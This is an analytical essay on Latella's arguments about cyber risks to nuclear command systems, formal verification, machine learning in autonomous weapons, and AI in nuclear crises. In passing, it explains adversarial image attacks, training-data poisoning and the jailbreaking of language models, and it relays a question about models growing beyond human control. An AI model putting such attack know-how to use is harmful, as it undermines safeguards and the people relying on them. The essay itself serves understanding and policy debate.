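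He attributes the policy to both the 2018 and 2022 Nuclear Posture Reviews from the Pentagon, but their wording differs. The 2018 review listed examples of such attacks: those on civilian populations or infrastructure, nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. The 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" but dropped the list, and referred to deterring a narrow range of other strategic attacks with very serious consequences. A cyber attack on NC3 might still fall within that range, but an attack on a power grid seems less likely to qualify than it did in 2018. In both reviews, the United States says only that it would consider nuclear use.

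The policy's threat of retaliation may help keep rivals out of NC3, but a government can only retaliate against an attacker it can identify. Latella stresses how hard that is with cyber weapons. An attacker can plant a program and activate it later. Until then the victim does not know about the attack, and is unlikely to be able to say who was responsible.

The indirect link would exist even if every government renounced nuclear responses to cyber attacks. Latella bases this argument on Andrew Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb*. In a crisis, a government that merely suspects an intrusion may doubt that its warning data are correct and that its orders would get through. Nuclear deterrence has long depended on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack. Latella argues that a government without this confidence may be more inclined to strike first or more reluctant to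 reduce its arsenal, and that accidental nuclear use may become more likely.

A simple inequality helps to test the claim about striking first. Let $p$ be a leader's estimate of the chance that the other side is about to attack, $W$ the loss from waiting if the attack comes, and $F$ the loss from striking first and suffering whatever retaliation follows. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first looks better when

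$$pW > F,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{F}{W}.$$

Suppose $W$ is 100 and $F$ is 90. The leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. Unreliable warning data might raise $p$, and doubt about being able to retaliate later might raise $W$. Both changes support Latella's argument. But a leader who does not trust the command system cannot rely on it for a first strike either, so $F$ rises too. If $W$ rises to 120 and $F$ to 108, the threshold is still 90 per cent. Suspicion of the warning data could even lower $p$, because the leader may dismiss a real alarm as false. Logic alone doesn't establish which effect is larger.

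Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this in a wargame with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They found that fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because having a way into the other side's nuclear command systems drew players into more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Vulnerability also encouraged players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

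The wargame counts against Latella's claim that doubt makes governments more inclined to strike first, the step in his argument for which he offers the least evidence, although a wargame cannot reproduce what a president would feel. It gives some support to his conclusion about accidental use, but for a different reason, which is that delegation and automation both leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

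### Security by design

Latella's remedy is security by design, which means treating security as a requirement from the first stage of design instead of patching flaws after someone finds them. He includes formal methods among the techniques for this, but writes that few sectors use them at every stage of development because many people think they cost too much.

One of the exceptions he cites is the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its software in 2018. The helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Klein's group had proved correct against its specification. The kernel divides the computer into compartments and controls all communication between them. The engineers put software they did not trust, such as the camera's, in a separate compartment. They then gave professional attackers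 control of that compartment, and the attackers could not get out of it to disrupt the flight. The team installed the kernel underneath existing software, so the helicopter is not a pure case of security by design.

Klein's group had reported the cost of the kernel in 2009. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, and proving its 8,700 lines of C code correct took about eleven. The group spent a further nine person-years on tools and methods that others could reuse. The F-35 fighter, one version of which can carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code. At the same rate, a proof of all of it would take

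$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000}{8{,}700}\times 11 \approx 10{,}000\ \text{person-years}.$$

This is only a rough guide, since the effort may not grow in proportion to the code. But it explains why the Little Bird's engineers relied on proof for the small part that keeps the other parts separate, and accepted that some of the rest might contain faults.

AI may change this calculation, because it can now write long computer-checked proofs, even in research mathematics, and proof took more work than any other part of the kernel. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so an AI's mistakes waste computing time but do not let a false proof through. If the eleven person-years of proof shrank to almost nothing, the two person-years of design would remain, and someone would still have to state what the software must do. AI can help write that specification, but a proof checker cannot judge whether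 it is the right one. A system may satisfy a badly written specification for trivial reasons, just as every pixel in an entirely blue image satisfies "blue surrounded by red". For nuclear systems, finding such mistakes takes people who understand both the logic and the military procedures, and much of what they need to read is secret. Automating the proofs would therefore remove much of the cost that Latella complains of, but a verified command system would still be expensive.

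Proofs also do not address some of the dangers Latella lists. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as specified, which would not be true of a chip that an adversary had altered in the factory. An insider with legitimate access may not need to exploit a software flaw.

Better software would help most by reducing a government's doubts about its own forces, because its engineers can examine the proofs. It would do less to reassure a rival, since nuclear powers are very unlikely to publish the code of their command systems. Only a political decision can change the policy of considering a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack.

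In his review, Latella highlights Lin's main recommendation, which is also a matter of policy, that governments should not use nuclear assets for conventional purposes, even when the equipment could do both jobs. Latella warns that modernisation plans often integrate nuclear command systems with conventional ones instead. If an enemy broke into a shared communications network to disrupt a conventional battle, the government under attack would see an intrusion into its nuclear command system and might have no way of telling that the enemy was targeting only its conventional forces.

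## His argument on machine learning in weapons

A proof that a program is correct needs a specification, and nobody can specify what an enemy tank looks like from every angle and in any weather. Machine learning avoids the problem by having a program set its own parameters from examples. Latella argues that programs made this way are too unreliable to decide on their own whom to kill in war.

Latella made this argument with the physicist Gian Piero Siroli and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. Their 2023 chapter for non-specialists, *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, explains how machine learning works and sets out its weaknesses. It appears in an open-access book on drones and autonomous weapons by Battistelli, Bertieri, the Nobel-winning physicist Giorgio Parisi and others.

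### The technical case

A computer stores a black-and-white image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns such a list into a probability for each kind of object, where $\theta$ stands for its many adjustable parameters. In supervised learning, people first label $N$ example images. Training is then a search for the parameters that make the average error as small as possible:

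$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ measures how far the program's answer is from that label. Developers test the trained program on a second set of images. If it does well enough, they use it on new ones.

The formula doesn't refer to tanks or civilians, so the program learns about them only from the examples. Latella and colleagues mention a British medical school whose algorithm rejected qualified women and minority applicants because it was trained on a biased panel's past decisions. Good examples are especially scarce in war. An army can photograph its own vehicles, but not the disguises an enemy will use on its vehicles in a future war. The enemy may also slip misleading examples into the training data, an attack called poisoning.

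The three also point out that different algorithms can give quite different answers to the same problem. If two classifiers disagree on 6 per cent of images, at least one is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates average at least 3 per cent. Disagreement can also be useful, because an engineer can run both programs and pass the disputed cases to a person. The differences between algorithms are therefore a better argument for human checks than against machine learning itself. Latella and colleagues accept machine learning as a support for decisions but object to using it as the only basis for one.

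Their third point is that a trained program is a black box. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of parameters that nobody chose individually, so in practice even its programmers can't work out why it gave a particular answer for a particular image.

This matters most when the answer is absurd. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered the pixels of a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to care, and the program classified the bus as an ostrich. A simplified program shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight of size $w$, positive or negative, and adds up the results to get a score for "ostrich". Random changes of size $\varepsilon$ to every pixel mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the score upwards:

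$$\text{random change}\approx\varepsilon w\sqrt{n},\qquad \text{deliberate change}=\varepsilon w n.$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the deliberate change has 224 times the effect of a random change of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to very small changes in roughly this way. Tests with random blur or noise could therefore miss a fault that an enemy would be looking for. The attack also works on physical objects photographed by a camera. Latella and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is unacceptable in a system that selects and strikes targets.

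They add these technical grounds to the ethical and legal ones, which other chapters of the book cover. The ethical objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it never makes a mistake. The legal objection is mainly that armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, and that someone must answer for violations. The technical objection overlaps with the legal one, since a program that misidentifies people will break the law. But it can also persuade commanders who have no moral objection, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a bird might also mistake their own troops for the enemy.

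This argument is narrower than the ethical case in two ways. It does not cover autonomous weapons that work without machine learning, such as a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. It could also stop applying if the engineering improves, which is presumably why Latella and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current state of the art.

### What general-purpose models have changed

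AI has advanced a long way since they wrote the chapter, whose latest web reference dates from September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They described the AI of the time as "narrow", meaning good at specific, well-defined tasks. General AI, which could apply what it learned in one field to another, was not available, and they did not expect "super AI", better than people in every field, in the near future.

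This part of the chapter is out of date. A single model can now write software, discuss a legal case, interpret photographs and prove new theorems in research mathematics. Such models are general by the chapter's criterion. No model is better than people at everything, so super AI in the chapter's sense has not arrived, but models already outperform most specialists in some fields. The chapter describes super AI as a distant prospect with a confidence that looks misplaced.

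One of their reasons was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. Developers of general-purpose models largely avoided this by training on an enormous range of material at once. The model can then pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without changing its parameters.

Latella described this change in his review of *Machina Sapiens*, an introduction to language models by Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence. The review appeared in *Le rotte del Nord tra ghiacci, geografia e strategie*, the June 2024 issue of Archivio Disarmo's journal, IRIAD Review. Latella reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had done well in examinations up to university level, and that models had shown abilities their makers had neither programmed nor foreseen. He recommends the book as an excellent starting point, though he finds its account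 of how the models work a little superficial. He praises Cristianini's honesty in admitting that nobody yet knows how ChatGPT really works.

The new models therefore did not remove his worry about opacity, and their unforeseen abilities make it harder to be sure what a weapon would do. Cristianini asks, by analogy with nuclear fission, whether models have a critical size beyond which people could no longer control them. Latella relays this as a question for science to answer.

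Neural networks can still be deliberately deceived. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Rossolini, 2025), a thesis from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, lists altered images, adversarial objects and unfamiliar inputs among the threats to them. Language models are vulnerable to a similar attack called jailbreaking, in which a user's wording leads the model to break its rules. Latella's review compares this to hypnosis. Jailbreaking is hard to prevent because training a model to withhold dangerous information does not remove that information from the model.

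Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote in September 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as analysing intelligence for nuclear decisions. Kimball repeated that judgement in July 2026 in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Models had improved considerably in between, so Shanahan's judgement is better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of today's error rates.

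The black-box claim needs more qualification. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a model represents internally and trace a few of its computations, but they can't fully explain an arbitrary answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, although the written steps do not always match what produced the answer. Some people reject the term altogether. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Tafani 2026), circulated in May 2026 on the mailing list Latella uses, argues that experts do understand the computational properties of these networks. A list member replied that a giant network is comprehensible but, unlike a pendulum or a database, not reproducible. Neither point helps a commander much, because he needs to know why the program has marked a particular lorry as a target, not how the arithmetic works in general.

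### Civilian harm and the cost of abstaining

Latella and colleagues never compare machines with soldiers, and this is the largest gap in their argument. Soldiers also misidentify people, and often can't explain afterwards why they fired. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could do better, because it feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. If learned weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same conditions, refusing to use them would mean more civilian deaths. The example of a bus misread as an ostrich doesn't answer this objection, because it shows that machines make strange mistakes but not that they make more mistakes than soldiers.

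A better answer is that copies of a program make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a situation. About ten will misjudge it, and the chance that more than 30 will is less than one in a million. If 1,000 drones run the same program in the same situation, they also make ten errors on average, but in the extreme case this means no errors 99 times in 100 and 1,000 errors the other time. (Soldiers under the same orders share some mistakes too, so the real difference is smaller.) An enemy who finds the situation that fools the program can then create it deliberately. Cheap weapons may also lead armies to attack more often, which could kill more civilians even if the error rate per attack is lower.

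These are reasons to doubt Arkin's claim, but they do not refute it. A fair comparison would need data from real engagements, which armies rarely publish.

The other argument for using machine learning in weapons is that rivals will use it. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It warned that defending against adversaries that have AI without using it oneself was "an invitation to disaster". Latella and his colleagues reply that such statements echo radical positions they consider dangerous. They call for a thorough discussion of the risks of military AI and how to govern them. They also reject the belief that enough data and computing power will solve any problem, and insist that reliable systems need sound engineering principles.

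That reply does not really answer the commission's point. If an attack comes too fast for people to react, a country that waits for a human decision may lose, however well engineered its systems are. But the commission's warning is a reason to use AI somewhere in the armed forces, and many military uses involve no decision to kill. The commission itself recommended that Washington declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which the chapter does not mention. The main dispute is over defences that must fire within seconds.

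American policy has followed the commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy in January 2026 that treats military adoption of AI as a race.

### Evidence that a weapon is reliable

Suppose a government asked for evidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 10,000. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $p$, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so

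$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\gtrsim\frac{3}{p}=30{,}000.$$

The weapon would have to pass 30,000 trials without error, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials. It would no longer apply if, for example, a new kind of camouflage came into use.

Dependability researchers have worked on such problems for decades, and Latella thinks the AI community makes too little use of what they know. In a footnote to his chapter in the Italian foreign ministry's report, MAECI (2025), he writes that AI researchers have recently begun to consider reliability and safety in the design of AI systems, but without applying knowledge from dependability research. In the main text, he finds it worrying that developers do not seem to consider security by design for new AI hardware and software.

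The footnote cites only one work, a 2025 paper by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others on a safer alternative to AI agents. One paper is thin evidence about a whole field, and Bengio does not neglect design. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation for "safe-by-design" AI (LawZero 2025). Latella's complaint must be that such researchers are starting afresh when they could build on existing methods.

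Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives him some support. It describes how AI safety researchers, convinced that they had little time, built their own channels for sharing work outside the traditional journals. An engineer in aviation or railways may never come across their work, and they may never come across hers. But the separation is not complete. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has worked on safety cases, a method that comes from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

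Some of the older methods also do not transfer easily. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes functional safety assessment, a standard practice that runs from hazard analysis through specification and design to verification. A learned classifier cannot get past the specification step, because nobody can write a specification for it. Engineers can still specify the system around the classifier, for instance by requiring that the weapon not fire outside a given area or without an operator's confirmation. Latella's advice is most useful for those parts of the system.

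### AI in a nuclear crisis

Latella and colleagues end the 2023 chapter with nuclear weapons, arguing that AI will add appreciably to the uncertainty and confusion that cyber attacks already create in a crisis. As an example, they quote a Harvard study on how poisoned data could make a sensor classify a friend as an enemy, or miss an enemy. In June 2025 Latella sent colleagues *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (Latella, 2025).

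Their point about scarce data applies with particular force to missile warning. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so a learned warning system must train on tests and simulations. The rarity of attacks also affects how far anyone should trust an alarm. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that the system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Then

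$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})\approx\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-3}}\approx 0.001,$$

and about 999 alarms in 1,000 are false. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, ten out of eleven would still be false. It would have greatly improved the system, yet officers who had never seen a false alarm in their careers might be more inclined to believe the next one.

AI could therefore reduce uncertainty as well as add to it, a possibility that Latella and colleagues do not explore. It came up at a Washington meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting lists eight kinds of use for AI in the nuclear forces, from maintenance to advising the president. Participants considered AI less risky in research and development, but thought that using it to support decisions could be extremely dangerous. One panellist argued that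 slowness can help to calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

AI is already used in parts of the American NC3 system, according to the same report. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, not to launch decisions.

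Alice Saltini, not Latella, wrote the fullest Italian treatment of this subject, the fourth chapter of the foreign ministry's report. Besides the technical problems, she warns that officers may defer too much to a machine's advice or systematically reject it, and that either habit can distort a decision even when the machine works perfectly.

### Where the rules stand

On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to hold further discussions aimed at producing rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026),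 an Associated Press story published by ABC News, stressed the lack of any firm commitment, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The New Indian Express, presented the outcome as a way towards an international agreement.

Until then, the general law of war applies to armies that use weapons with machine learning, but no global treaty specifically covers these weapons. The technical case would support a strict rule today. But if the rule rested on that case alone, governments could ask to lift it as soon as a weapon passed its tests, so anyone who wants a permanent ban also needs the ethical case.

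Nuclear-armed states agree more readily about their own launch decisions. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, collects their statements. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle for the United States and China in November 2024. In 2026 Russia told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

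Governments can change these declarations of policy. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies keeping AI in command systems under human control if they had not already done so, but its resolutions do not bind them. Saltini notes that some nuclear-armed states have made no formal declaration, and that nobody has an effective way to verify the others' promises. A human "in the loop" can also still approve whatever the machine recommends. Kimball wants AI used for early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority, which a country's own engineers could at least check.
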